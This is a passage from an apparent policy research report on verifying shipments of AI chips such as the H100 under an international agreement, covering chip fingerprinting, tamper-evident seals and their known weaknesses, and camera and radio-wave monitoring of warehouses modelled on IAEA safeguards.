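A year later, members of the same group reviewed the field in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues wrote that tamper evidence in PUFs is "generally assumed and seldom verified". Attackers can remove up to 99 per cent of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM response, whereas one small hole was enough to change the epoxy token's response. The reviewers attribute the problem to manufacturers wanting a PUF whose response stays the same as the temperature changes and the chip ages, because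 a PUF that robust also tends to give the same response after tampering. Their preferred remedy is a PUF that senses damage to its surroundings, such as a protective coating or an enclosure.

Against a state adversary, an SRAM PUF is roughly as good as a stored key that disappears when the power is off. This is useful, but someone who reads the pattern once can make a dummy that replays it. An unchanged SRAM fingerprint is also very weak evidence for premise 3 (nobody altered the chip).

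The number of chips to be forged matters as much as the difficulty of forging each one. It seems plausible that a state could forge 24 chips in a laboratory, but not 10,000. The reviewers' example of reading memory contents uses a microcontroller with 180-nanometre features. The H100 is made with a far denser process, which makes its memory harder to read, though how much harder is unknown.

### Graphics processors already in service

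Nobody can build a PUF into a finished chip, so for H100s already in data centres, an inspector has to find a fingerprint in something the chips already do.

The contents of a chip's memory at start-up were an obvious candidate for a fingerprint. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen read them from 17 Nvidia GTX 295 devices, an older kind of graphics processor (*Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, 2015). Readings from the same device differed by about 5 per cent and readings from different devices by 40 to 60 per cent, more than enough to tell 10,000 chips apart. After they updated the driver, the software that controls the card, the new version cleared much of the memory before they could read it. They could get no data from a newer Nvidia card or from any card made by ATI, Nvidia's rival.

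Clearing memory prevents one program from reading another's data, so manufacturers are unlikely to stop doing it unless an agreement gives them a reason. Even if they did, the host would still have full control of the machine, and Van Aubel and colleagues warn that anyone with such control could read the fingerprint and impersonate the device.

More recent work measures timing. A graphics processor contains many execution units built to the same design, and *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, 2022) showed that small differences in their speed are enough to distinguish devices with the same hardware and software. The paper studied how websites could track visitors.

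Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, adapted the idea to AI chips. In their test, the chip's execution units race to add one to a shared counter, repeatedly, and the order in which they reach it is the fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the pattern of delays before each race, so each seed works as a new challenge. They ran the test ten times with each of two seeds on 24 H200s, close relatives of the H100, enrolling eight of each ten runs and using the other two as checks. A single check identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match of two checks identified every chip correctly.

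This is the closest thing to a ready-made fingerprint for the example shipment. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so two runs on all 10,000 chips would take about two hours, not counting setup, even if the inspector tested one eight-chip server at a time.

The accuracy is harder to judge. An error rate of 1.2 per cent means 120 wrong answers in 10,000, enough to hide 24 missing chips. The paired result is better, but its 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to 98.5 per cent accuracy, so 150 errors in 10,000 are still plausible. Finding the closest match is also harder among 10,000 chips than among 24. An inspector who knows which chip should be in each slot has an easier job, since each reading needs to match only one enrolled chip.

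Tee and Happel say they did not test the effects of transport, power cycling or temperature changes, and the example shipment goes through all three. They also don't know whether someone could simulate a chip fast enough to answer in its place. They suggest developing many fingerprinting functions and keeping some in reserve, so that a host can't prepare for all of them. This seems sensible, but the inspector would also have to enrol every chip with the reserve functions without letting the host see the code.

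*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* uses another timing measurement, the delay between each execution unit and different regions of memory. On one Nvidia card, the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, and every later map of the delays had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. The method separated two chips perfectly, but they were different products, so the experiment does not show that it can distinguish one H100 from another.

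The same measurements may be more useful for checking what type of chip is in the server. An H200's memory system splits its 132 execution units into two groups of 66, a B200's splits 148 into two groups of 74, and an older V100's has no split. A host passing off V100s as H200s would have to fake both this layout and the name the chip reports.

A good fingerprint also has to resist the host's attempts to make it fail. *CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting ordinary processors, defines stability as resistance to both passive change and deliberate interference. Suppose a host diverts 24 chips, puts 24 others in their slots and blames the mismatches on ageing. That excuse is believable if genuine chips often fail to match. The inspector needs a rule that treats an unmatched chip as missing until the host accounts for it, and the rule is tolerable only if the false-reject rate is very low.

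### Fingerprints that need no power

These electronic methods all fail on a chip that won't switch on, which is a serious gap at a site where chips are destroyed. Surface texture is an alternative way to identify an object. In 2005, Buchanan and colleagues scanned paper, plastic cards and packaging with a laser and found that each item's microscopic roughness was distinctive. They could still recognise sheets of paper after crumpling, soaking and baking them. Circuit boards and chip packages also have random texture, in the weave of the board, the solder joints and the grain of the plastic. The arithmetic is the same as for a PUF, with image features in place of memory bits.

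If an object's natural surface isn't distinctive enough, an inspector can add one that is. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the reflective particle tag for arms control. It is a clear coating full of tiny mineral flakes, applied directly to the object. A reading device lights the tag from several directions and photographs the glints. Each flake lies at its own angle, so a different set glints under each light. A printed photograph of the tag would not reproduce this effect, so a forger would have to copy the position and tilt of the flakes. These tags are passive, cheap and simple enough for both sides to examine, which matters when neither trusts the other's electronics. Even so, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear missiles and its successor New START instead used alphanumeric identifiers that the inspected side applied itself.

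On an H100, the heat sink again blocks the view of the die. An inspector who leaves it on can photograph only surfaces that identify the board, not the die. At ten minutes per module, removing the heat sinks from the example shipment would take about 1,670 hours of work.

This method suits chips on their way to destruction much better, because nobody needs their heat sinks again. At the departure site, inspectors could run a final electronic check on the chips that still work, have the heat sinks removed and photograph the chip packages. They could then check the packages against the photographs on arrival. The history of a chip that was already dead at departure would still be uncertain, but a host could not swap it in transit without also forging its surface.

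### What enrolment leaves open

Every fingerprint in this section shows only that an object is the one that somebody enrolled. If that object was a dummy, or a real chip that the host had already altered, a later match would show only that it was still the same dummy or altered chip. Premise 1 (the chip that left was the declared one) therefore needs evidence other than the fingerprint.

The best time to enrol a chip is at the factory, before any host has had it. Tee and Happel assume registration before sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that fewer than two dozen facilities were making the most advanced classes of chip in 2023, which makes a register of new chips manageable. Ansari lists PUFs among the possible identifiers for such a register but says their security and feasibility need more research. Factory enrolment also requires trusting whoever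 runs the equipment. A manufacturer-resistant PUF stops the factory from making two chips with the same fingerprint, but a dishonest employee could still register a chip that never went to the declared buyer.

The H100s in the example shipment left the factory years ago, so the inspector has to enrol them where they are. Enrolment requires a broader examination than any later check. The inspector can test whether each chip computes as fast as an H100 should and has all 80 gigabytes of memory, verify its signature, and compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records. Dummies, dead chips and the slower plug-in cards would fail. A working H100 with a subtle modification might pass every test, and its enrolled fingerprint would then help it pass later checks.

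Fingerprints can expose one form of cheating during enrolment. A host that has hidden 24 chips could show the inspector another 24 twice, with new labels the second time. The inspector could not detect this from stickers, but could by comparing every new fingerprint with all the earlier ones. For 10,000 chips that takes about 50 million comparisons, and with the 26-bit threshold from the example, the expected number of false matches is 0.0002. The inspector has to use the same challenge on every chip, and should keep enrolled chips away from those still waiting.

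Enrolment may also have to be repeated. A driver update could change or erase a timing fingerprint, as Van Aubel and colleagues found with start-up memory, and a repair can change a surface. If the host installs the update before calling the inspector, the inspector can't link the new fingerprint to the old one, and the host could have substituted a different chip. The inspector should read the old fingerprint, watch the update and take the new fingerprint in a single visit.

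## Seals and tamper-evident containers

An inspector who fingerprints a chip at departure and again on arrival can show that it is the same chip, but can't rule out that someone altered or ran it during the 33 days in between. To rule that out, the inspector needs evidence that nobody opened the crate, usually from a seal.

A seal records that someone has opened a container. Unlike a lock, it doesn't have to delay or discourage intruders, so it may be no stronger than a strip of tape. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) defines "defeating" a seal as opening it and then closing it again, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without anyone noticing. Ripping a seal off a crate doesn't defeat it, because the next inspector will see that it is missing. Each seal needs a unique identifier, such as a serial number or a random pattern, because otherwise the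 host could open the crate and put on a new seal of the same model.

Tamper resistance and tamper response go beyond tamper evidence. Tamper resistance makes an intrusion slow or difficult, for example with hard resin or thick steel. With tamper response, a device reacts to an intrusion, usually by erasing its secret keys. If the device reacts to a false alarm, whatever it erases or destroys is lost, whereas a false alarm from a seal only requires an inspection.

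A seal also covers only the opening it closes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its glossary (IAEA, 2022) describes a sealing system with three components: the container, the means of attaching the seal, and the seal itself. Inspectors have to examine all three, because someone could, for example, remove a crate's back panel and leave the seal on the lid intact.

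### The seals that nuclear inspectors use

The IAEA had 24,800 seals installed at nuclear facilities in 2018 (IAEA, 2020) and about 275 inspectors. One seal on each of the 1,250 crates in the example shipment would add about 5 per cent to the number of seals.

For decades the agency's standard seal was a small metal cap, about the size of a large coin, on a loop of wire. It works as follows:

1. Before use, technicians in Vienna make random marks on the inside of a numbered cap and record an image of them.
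2. At the site, an inspector threads a wire through the lid and body of the container and fastens both ends inside the base of the seal.
3. The inspector snaps the cap onto the base. The two halves are meant not to come apart again without visible damage.
4. On a later visit, an inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna.
5. Technicians open the seal and compare the marks inside it with the original image.

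The random marks serve the same purpose as the mineral flakes in a reflective particle tag. This seal is cheap and needs no power, but the inspector can't fully verify it on site. At the end of the example shipment, either 1,250 crates would sit unopened until a laboratory in another country returned its results, or the host would unpack them before anyone knew whether the seals were genuine.

Fibre-optic loop seals remove that delay. The inspector passes a cable containing many thin optical fibres through the container and closes its ends in a plastic body, where a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone into the cable produces a pattern of bright and dark points that is unique to that closure. The inspector photographs the pattern, photographs it again at the next visit, and compares the two without removing the seal. Anyone who cuts the cable and rejoins it would have to reproduce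 the pattern to avoid detection.

Both of these seals are passive, meaning they have no electronics to monitor the loop. An active seal continuously sends light through a loop of optical fibre and logs the time whenever someone opens or closes it. The log is cryptographically protected, and the inspector can read it on site or, in some cases, remotely. Active seals are reusable but need batteries. Their log is especially valuable for chips because the length of an opening limits what someone could have done with them. For example, ten minutes is too short to train much of a model. A passive seal cannot show whether an opening lasted ten minutes or three weeks.

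In the early 2020s the agency began replacing the metal cap with a field-verifiable passive seal. The new seal also has a wire loop and no electronics, but an inspector checks the unique pattern on its body with a portable reader. It seems the best fit for a large number of crates, since it needs no battery and inspectors can verify it on the spot.

### What happened when people attacked seals

The largest public body of evidence on seals comes from a team that Roger Johnston led at Los Alamos and later Argonne, both US national laboratories. By 2010 the team had studied 244 designs, from cheap plastic seals to expensive electronic ones, and had defeated them with simple tools. Of these designs, 19 per cent played a role in nuclear safeguards.

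| Result for 244 seal designs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The time needed to carry out an attack on a seal gets the most attention, but it matters least here because a host with a warehouse has thirty days to do it. The time needed to devise an attack is more worrying. A small team took a median of 12 minutes, far less than the years of laboratory work an inspectorate might hope a state would need.

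More expensive seals took little longer to defeat. Across 393 attacks, Johnston and Warner found a correlation of only 0.10 between a seal's cost and the time needed to defeat it, with each extra dollar adding about a quarter of a second. High-tech seals did little better than low-tech ones, and many had weaknesses in their readers or communications that a simple wire seal doesn't have.

Inspectors also did badly at detecting tampering. At a 2006 conference on seals, 71 tamper-detection specialists examined tamper-evident packages, some of which a college student had opened and resealed with low-tech methods. As a group, the specialists did no better than chance.

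These results do not show that seals are useless. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, argue that a seal is no better than its "use protocol", which covers everything from buying and storing the seals to training the people who inspect them. They grade each defeat by the most thorough inspection it would survive:

- Type 1 survives the usual inspection.
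- Type 2 survives an unusually careful look at the outside.
- Type 3 survives careful examination of the inside as well.
- Type 4 survives the best forensic techniques available.

In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) classed about 15 per cent of 289 seal defeats as type 4, meaning that they could think of no method that would reveal them. The rest left traces that a known form of inspection could find, though some would require laboratory work. Simple changes to a seal or how it is used can often improve it dramatically, they write, but users almost never make them.

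Johnston and Garcia concede that sponsors rarely pay for blind trials, in which inspectors don't know which seals have been attacked, so many of the defeats depend on the team's judgement of what an inspector would miss. The published results also predate the field-verifiable seal. Still, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) report in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that they defeated at least 20 kinds of seal then in nuclear use. An inspectorate would be unwise to assume that its own seals can resist attack until a hostile team has tested them. The IAEA already requires a vulnerability assessment before it authorises equipment.

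As with the threshold for matching fingerprints, an inspector who misses fewer real attacks also raises more false alarms. Johnston and Garcia consider the two mistakes about equally bad for most users, except when a reliable follow-up examination is available. Working chips allow such an examination, so inspectors can accept more false alarms and respond to a suspicious seal by opening the crate and checking the fingerprints of eight chips.

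### Seals that erase a secret

Johnston and colleagues think conventional seals have a basic flaw because they must preserve the evidence of opening until an inspector arrives, which gives an intruder time to repair the damage or substitute a new seal. They propose "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret and erase it when opened. The intruder then has nothing to repair, because the secret's absence is the evidence of tampering.

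Their prototype, the Time Trap, had less than $8 worth of parts. The inspector loads it with a secret key, *k*, and keeps a copy. When its sensors detect an opening, the device erases the information it would need to produce later codes. It then displays the time, *t*, of the opening and a code that depends on both:

*code = f(k, t)*

An inspector who opens the crate on arrival should see the current time and the correct code for that minute. If the host had opened it on day five, the device could no longer produce the code for day 33. A counterfeit couldn't produce it either, because the host doesn't know *k*. An old code wouldn't match, because each of the journey's 47,520 minutes has its own code.

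This design relies on keeping a key secret rather than on inspectors spotting damage, which is an improvement when tired inspectors have 1,250 crates to check. Someone could still get past the sensors or read the key without triggering them. Johnston and Warner also list battery life, false alarms and control of the keys as unsolved problems, and say that almost nobody is interested in better seals.

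### Routers opened on their way to the customer

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 document from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that describes the kind of tampering a seal should reveal. NSA staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to foreign targets, diverted them to a secret location and installed hidden "beacons" that would later contact the agency. They then repacked the equipment and returned it to the delivery route. Photographs show staff opening a Cisco box and working on the device inside. The document calls such operations some of the most productive of the NSA unit responsible, and gives an example of a beacon that made contact several months after it was installed.

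An identity check would have missed this alteration, because the customer received the right number of genuine routers with valid serial numbers. A fingerprint taken at the factory would probably have matched too. Premises 1, 2 and 5 were true (the declared item left, the same item arrived, and none was missing), but premise 3 (nobody altered it) was false.

The case is weaker evidence of how well good seals work. The photographs show ordinary commercial packaging, and nothing in the document suggests that the boxes carried seals of the kind nuclear inspectors use or that the customers looked for signs of opening. The document also records what the NSA considered successes, so it gives no failure rate. It does show that a capable state can open a package, alter the contents and reclose it during a normal delivery. In the example shipment, the host has a month to do this and doesn't have to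 intercept anything.

Cisco said in 2015 that it would ship equipment for some sensitive customers to unrelated addresses, so that an agency would find it harder to know which boxes to intercept. This can hide a shipment from an outsider, but not from a host that owns the lorries. The host also has to worry about a foreign agency adding something to its chips on the way to a monitored facility, so both sides have a reason to want the crates sealed, even if they disagree about who may build the seals and whom to trust with them.

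### Enclosures that sense a hole in the wall

Some enclosures detect intrusion anywhere on their surface, including through a removable back panel. Bank security modules and payment terminals have long used a conductive mesh, a fine pattern of electrical tracks wrapped around the protected electronics. A circuit inside monitors the tracks and erases the device's keys if drilling or cutting breaks or shorts them. The circuit has to run all the time, so the enclosure needs a battery even during shipping, and a flat battery can look just like an attack.

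Immler and colleagues developed a version that needs no battery by combining the mesh with a physically unclonable function. Because of random variation in manufacturing, every crossing of two tracks stores a slightly different amount of electric charge. When the device starts up, a circuit under the cover checks for broken tracks, measures these differences and derives a key from them. A hole alters the measurements, so the device can't recover its key. In 2019 the group reported results for 115 covers made from ordinary flexible circuit board, including physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for protection comparable to the second-highest level in a US standard for cryptographic equipment.

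This is close to what a chip inspector would want, because the same measurement identifies the cover and provides evidence of tampering. However, the covers were made for circuit boards, which are much smaller than servers. Wrapping a DGX H100 would take almost two square metres of mesh, and wrapping the whole shipment would take more than 2,300. The server is switched off in its crate, so a wrapping for the journey could be completely closed, but a permanent one would have to let air through for cooling. Without a battery, the wrapping would show that someone had damaged it but not when.

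Radio waves can monitor the space inside an enclosure instead of its surface. A transmitter sends a signal that reflects around the inside of a metal case, and a receiver records the reflections, which change when an object is moved or added. In 2022, Staat and colleagues tested this with a machine that pushed needles into protected cases. In ideal conditions, they detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. In a running server, with its fans and changing temperatures, they reliably detected a needle 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm over ten days.

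Custody rarely requires that much sensitivity. Removing a module would disturb the signal far more than a needle does, so an inspector could set a looser threshold and get fewer false alarms. Only an attack on the chip's keys might be as subtle as a probe. Movement is the harder problem, because a server on a lorry shakes for three days, and a cable that shifts by a few millimetres could change the reflections without any tampering. The method therefore looks better suited to the thirty days in the warehouse, though someone would still have to show that it works for thirty days rather than ten.

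### Module, server, crate or lorry

What is sealed determines how many seals an inspector has to check and how much tampering could go undetected if the inspector misses one that was opened. Sealing the lorry's doors is cheapest, but it protects the chips for only three days if the host then unloads them into a warehouse. The host could avoid this by leaving the crates in closed shipping containers for all 33 days. The example shipment would fill 14 containers, with about 90 crates in each.

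The comparison below assumes that a check takes 5 minutes for a module in an already open server, 15 minutes for a server including unpacking, 5 minutes for a crate, and 30 minutes for a shipping container, where the inspector also has to examine the walls, floor and roof. It also assumes that one intact seal in a hundred looks suspicious, and that the inspector has a 50% chance of noticing if the host has defeated a seal.

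| Item sealed | Seals | Chips behind each seal | Inspection time | Expected false alarms | Chance of catching the removal of 24 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 10,000 | 1 | 833 hours | 100 | Almost 100% |
| Server | 1,250 | 8 | 313 hours | 12.5 | 87.5% |
| Crate | 1,250 | 8 | 104 hours | 12.5 | 87.5% |
| Shipping container | 14 | About 714 | 7 hours | 0.14 | 50% |

The expected number of chips to re-examine is 100 in every row. Sealing larger units seems to reduce false alarms, but each one involves more chips: about 714 for a container, compared with eight for a crate. With containers, there is an 87 per cent chance of no false alarm and a 13 per cent chance of having to unpack and test at least one container.

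Module seals catch almost everything in this calculation, but they are impractical for transport because inspectors would have to open every server to check them and would risk damaging the hardware. They make more sense for long-term use inside a monitored facility.

Sealing crates is better than sealing the servers inside them. Each holds the same eight chips, and inspectors can check a crate without unpacking it. A seal across a server's lid would also leave the power and network sockets exposed, so the host could run the server without breaking the seal. A closed crate prevents this. For the seal to be useful, the crate probably has to be a metal box with few joints instead of the usual cardboard or plywood. Four inspectors working eight-hour days could check all 1,250 crates in a little over three days.

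Adding container seals would take only seven more hours. To remove three servers, the host would then have to defeat three crate seals and at least one container seal, and the chance of catching it would rise from 87.5 to about 94 per cent. Electronic seals suit the containers, because 14 batteries are manageable and the seals' logs would show when any container was opened. The crates can have passive seals. Using two types also means that a method that defeats one won't defeat the other. For similar reasons, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures when nuclear material is hard to measure again.

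These percentages depend heavily on the assumed 50 per cent chance that an inspector notices a defeated seal. If the chance is 10 per cent, inspectors would detect the removal of three servers 27 per cent of the time with crate seals alone and 34 per cent of the time with both layers. If the host has found a type 4 defeat for both seals, the number of seals makes no difference. Training inspectors and testing the seals against attack beforehand would therefore help more than adding a third layer.

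Sampling is as unlikely to find three opened crates as three dummy servers. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose extensively testing perhaps one in every thousand newly made security devices for AI chips, which they calculate would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. The same sampling rate would have about a 2 per cent chance of catching any of 24 altered chips.

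### Is evidence of tampering enough for a treaty?

In 2026, Ansari argued that an agreement on AI chips should aim for tamper evidence rather than tamper-proof hardware. Ansari divides attackers into commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups, and states. For the first two, protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. States have laboratories that can probe or edit a chip directly, so no protection is certain to keep them out, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive. Ansari considers it enough for an attack to leave evidence that inspectors can later find, which is how the IAEA works.

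False alarms are another reason to prefer seals to enclosures that destroy the chips inside them when they detect tampering. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, such enclosures would destroy about 100 chips in the example shipment, worth roughly $3.1 million, and few hosts would accept that loss on every journey. When a seal gives a false alarm, the chips survive and the inspector examines them again. The IAEA likewise holds that an anomaly in one of its seals doesn't necessarily mean that anything is missing, and its inspectors check the material itself to find out.

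The argument about scale is weaker for transport than for the chips themselves. Editing a die takes a specialised laboratory, but the median cost of repeating an attack on a seal was nine cents. The MIRI draft also sets its threshold so low that a host needs only three servers to break the rules, so an attack doesn't have to scale. No seal on a crate would reveal a backdoor added at the factory. Ansari regards this kind of supply chain compromise as the more serious threat from states, because it would affect an entire production run.

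Critics also doubt that tampering will reliably leave evidence for inspectors to find. A letter in Physics Today's *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions* calls counterfeiting and tamper detection "largely unsolved problems". Aarne and Petrie want chips to travel in highly secure tamper-evident packaging but warn that existing methods of tamper evidence and tamper-proofing may be insufficient for high-stakes agreements. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, found that few seals seemed to be designed for disarmament. As Ansari acknowledges, the comparison with the IAEA also makes chips seem easier to track than they are, since nuclear material gives off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border.

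Politics could make a weak seal permanent. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* points out that measures that provide little security are easier to negotiate and can stand in for stronger ones until those are ready. Such measures can also get inspectors into a building, where the inspectors may notice other things. But a host that benefits from a weak seal has no reason to agree to a better one later, so the original agreement has to either include the better seal or require regular hostile testing.

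Better seals don't remove the delay between tampering and inspection. If an inspector discovers on day 33 that someone opened a crate on day 5, the chips may have been running for four weeks, and the thief still has any keys that were stolen. Tamper evidence is a reasonable standard for substituted or missing chips, because the inspector can still look for the chips and hold the host responsible. It is too weak by itself to protect secrets stored in the chip. Those also need tamper response, preferably a kind that erases the key and leaves the chip intact, so that a false alarm requires re-enrolling the chip rather than replacing a $31,000 processor.

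## Continuity of knowledge in storage and on the road

To maintain continuity of knowledge for the whole 33-day journey, an inspector has to combine seals with other evidence.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary often uses the term "continuity of knowledge" but has no entry for it. It does define the two tools that maintain it, containment and surveillance. Containment means structural features, such as walls and containers, that prevent undetected access to an item or undetected movement of it. Surveillance means collecting information through inspectors or recording devices. Finch, Chernikova and colleagues, in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*, define continuity of knowledge as uninterrupted and authentic information that lets the IAEA conclude that nobody is diverting nuclear material. They say inspectors must attain continuity before they can maintain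 it. For chips, inspectors attain it at enrolment, and seals and cameras can then preserve what the inspectors learned but can't correct any errors in it.

Continuity of knowledge differs from custody, security and accountancy. Custody concerns who holds the item, and a haulier can sign for every crate and still open one. Security concerns whether someone could steal it. Guards may keep burglars out of the warehouse, but they work for the host, which is the party under inspection. Accountancy concerns what the books show. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) defines the book inventory as the last physical inventory adjusted for all changes since. If a host with 10,000 chips swaps 24 working ones for broken ones, the books and the physical count will both still show 10,000. Conversely, a lost delivery note leaves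 a gap in the accounts, but the inspector still has continuity if the seals and recordings are intact.

### How an old verification stays valid

For the example shipment, the method would work like this:

1. Inspectors enrol the chips, watch workers pack them, and seal the crates and shipping containers.
2. The host keeps the containers inside a closed boundary, such as a locked hall.
3. Cameras record the boundary and the containers.
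4. On arrival, inspectors check the seals, examine the containers and look for gaps in the recordings.
5. If they find no sign of an opening, they conclude that the chips are in the same condition as at step 1.

The conclusion holds only if every route to the chips crosses the boundary and every crossing leaves a trace that lasts until an inspector looks. Each tool covers gaps in the others. A camera can show who approached a crate and when, but not what is inside. If the camera's view is blocked, a passive seal still protects the contents, although it can't show when someone opened it.

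The IAEA uses containment and surveillance partly because they cover the periods when inspectors are away, which reduces the need to measure material again. These measures matter less for confirming a chip's identity, which an inspector can recheck on arrival. But no test on arrival can reliably show that nobody copied a chip's key or ran the chip for three weeks. Spent nuclear fuel on its way to permanent burial poses a similar problem. Finch and colleagues note that inspectors can't measure the fuel again once it is underground, so they have to rely on continuity of knowledge to an unprecedented degree.

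### When two methods fail together

The IAEA uses two methods on items that are hard to measure again. This works best when the methods fail for different reasons. If a camera and an electronic seal each miss 10 per cent of intrusions, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same intrusion 1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that some of the failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut or a corrupt technician who services both devices. Let *c* be the probability that the shared cause disables both, and *r* the probability that each device fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. Then:

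*P(both miss) = c + (1 − c)r²*

In the table, each device still misses 10 per cent of intrusions overall. Only the shared part changes.

| Probability of the shared cause | Probability that both devices miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

With a 2 per cent chance of a shared cause of failure, the pair fails more than two and a half times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Eliminating the shared cause would reduce the pair's failure rate from 2.7 to 0.7 per cent, while adding a third device with the same weakness would reduce the rate only to 2.1 per cent.

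These figures hold only if the shared cause occurs by chance, but a host that controls the electricity can choose when to cut the power. The devices therefore need their own batteries, and the inspector has to treat any gap without a confirmed cause as a possible intrusion, even if the host offers an innocent explanation. The people who install the devices should also be different from those who review the data, because otherwise bribing one person could compromise both steps.

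### Thirty days in a warehouse

Suppose the shipment's 14 containers stand closed in a hall with one working entrance. The host can lock the other doors and the inspector can seal them, but people must still be able to escape a fire. American and British specialists faced this problem when they rehearsed the monitored dismantlement of a nuclear weapon (*ESARDA Bulletin*, 2014). They secured the main door overnight with a bar of polystyrene and aluminium foil, which anyone could break in an emergency but which was hard to repair without a visible join.

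Six cameras might be enough for the hall, with two at the entrance and four covering the containers and walls. In the exercise, every camera stood in a tamper-evident enclosure and in view of at least one other camera, so nobody could approach one unseen. Finch and colleagues describe a newer IAEA camera that records up to four fields of view at once. Using it would reduce the equipment needed, but all four views could be lost together.

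The floor is easy to overlook. The cameras in the exercise covered every other surface of the room, and the specialists had no tamper-evident flooring ready to use. Inspectors also can't see the underside of a shipping container. The IAEA seals spent-fuel containers to an immovable object so that nobody has to lift them to check underneath. Sealing a shipping container to an anchor in the warehouse floor should work too.

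The inspector also needs to know that the images are genuine. A camera can hold a private key and sign each image together with its time and sequence number. A changed image would fail the signature check, and a deleted one would leave a gap in the sequence. But a signature shows only which camera took the image, and someone could still stage the scene in front of the lens. This is another reason to have a second camera watching the first. The inspector could also send a random number to a display in the hall and check that it appears in the next images, so that old footage could not be passed off as current.

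Sending the data off-site shortens the delay between tampering and discovery. Nuclear Engineering International describes an early trial in Switzerland in which two cameras and two electronic seals sent signed and encrypted data by satellite to IAEA headquarters. Modern systems also report their own condition, including faults and signs of tampering, and keep a local copy of all their data, so a lost connection doesn't necessarily break continuity. If the camera kept recording and the stored images arrive later with no gaps in their numbering, the inspector still has a complete record. Images can't be recovered for any period when the camera itself had stopped.

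The seals can use the same link. Finch and colleagues describe an electronic seal that inspectors can connect in a chain and read through one connection. A chain can hold up to 32 seals, more than enough for the 14 containers. A cut cable would interrupt the reports from every seal beyond the break, but each seal keeps its own log.

Someone has to review the images, and six cameras taking one a minute produce about 259,000 in thirty days. At one second each, reviewing them all would take 72 hours. Software can pick out the images in which something has changed. If these were 2 per cent of the total and took ten seconds each, the review would take just over 14 hours. Taking one image a minute also leaves 59 seconds unseen, so the interval has to be shorter than the fastest useful intrusion. Opening a container, removing a crate and closing it again would probably take several minutes. Defeating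 a seal might take less than one minute, so the cameras shouldn't protect only the seals.

Matching the images to the host's declarations brings a further saving. The IAEA describes a near-real-time system that compares the events an operator declares with those the IAEA's equipment records. If the two agree, the system can notify the operator that it is safe to take an irreversible step, such as welding a fuel canister shut. At a chip destruction site, switching on the shredder would be a comparable step.

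In the American and British exercise, both sides underestimated how long the review would take. The delays left the inspecting side less time to investigate anomalies and reduced its confidence in the data. The specialists relied heavily on the cameras and concluded that the seals and enclosures would only partly make up for losing them. They did not test what it would take to keep the cameras running for an extended period, so the exercise is weak evidence about a thirty-day stay.

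### Radio waves in a closed room

The physical principle used to detect a needle inside a server case also works for monitoring a whole room. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for monitoring stored nuclear warheads, whose owners may refuse cameras or regular visits. The paper also suggests using it for data centres.

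The test room was a steel container 6 m long, 2.2 m wide and 2.1 m high. It held empty steel drums, a transmitting antenna, a receiving antenna and 20 small aluminium mirrors on motors. Turning a mirror or moving a drum changed the radio reflections, so the whole room worked as a physically unclonable function. The mirror positions were the challenge, and the signal strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz was the response.

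An inspector would visit once to install the equipment, record the responses to a secret list of random challenges, and seal the room. The inspector would then send challenges from the list remotely, perhaps one a minute, and the host would have to respond within a short time limit. The inspector could mix in other random challenges, which the host couldn't tell apart from those on the list. The host could own and operate all the electronics, because a correct answer is supposed to require the undisturbed room.

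Over four weeks, responses to the same challenge stayed much closer together than responses to different challenges. Moving one drum by about a millimetre changed the response by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation. Moving it 7.5 mm had as much effect as removing it.

A host could cheat by learning to predict the responses and then opening the room. It couldn't record them all, because the mirrors have at least 8^20 (about 10^18) usefully different settings, and at 0.4 seconds each this would take around 15 billion years. Simulating the room's physics within the time limit was also far beyond the supercomputer simulations of the time. Machine learning came closer, but neural networks that Tobisch and colleagues trained on about a million responses still failed to fool the system when it used 16 to 20 mirrors. They extrapolated that an attacker would need about 3 million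 responses to defeat 16 mirrors and 11 million to defeat 20.

The margin for the example shipment is therefore rather thin. In thirty days, a host could collect at most about 6.5 million responses. It could defeat 16 mirrors after two weeks and have another two weeks to work on the chips. Twenty mirrors would be enough for the full thirty days, but only until someone found a learning method that needed about 40 per cent less data. Tobisch and colleagues assume that better networks improve the results only by a constant factor, but a factor of less than two would be enough to defeat 20 mirrors in that time. More mirrors would help, since defeating 25 would take about 40 million responses and six months of measurement if the trend between 16 and 20 continued.

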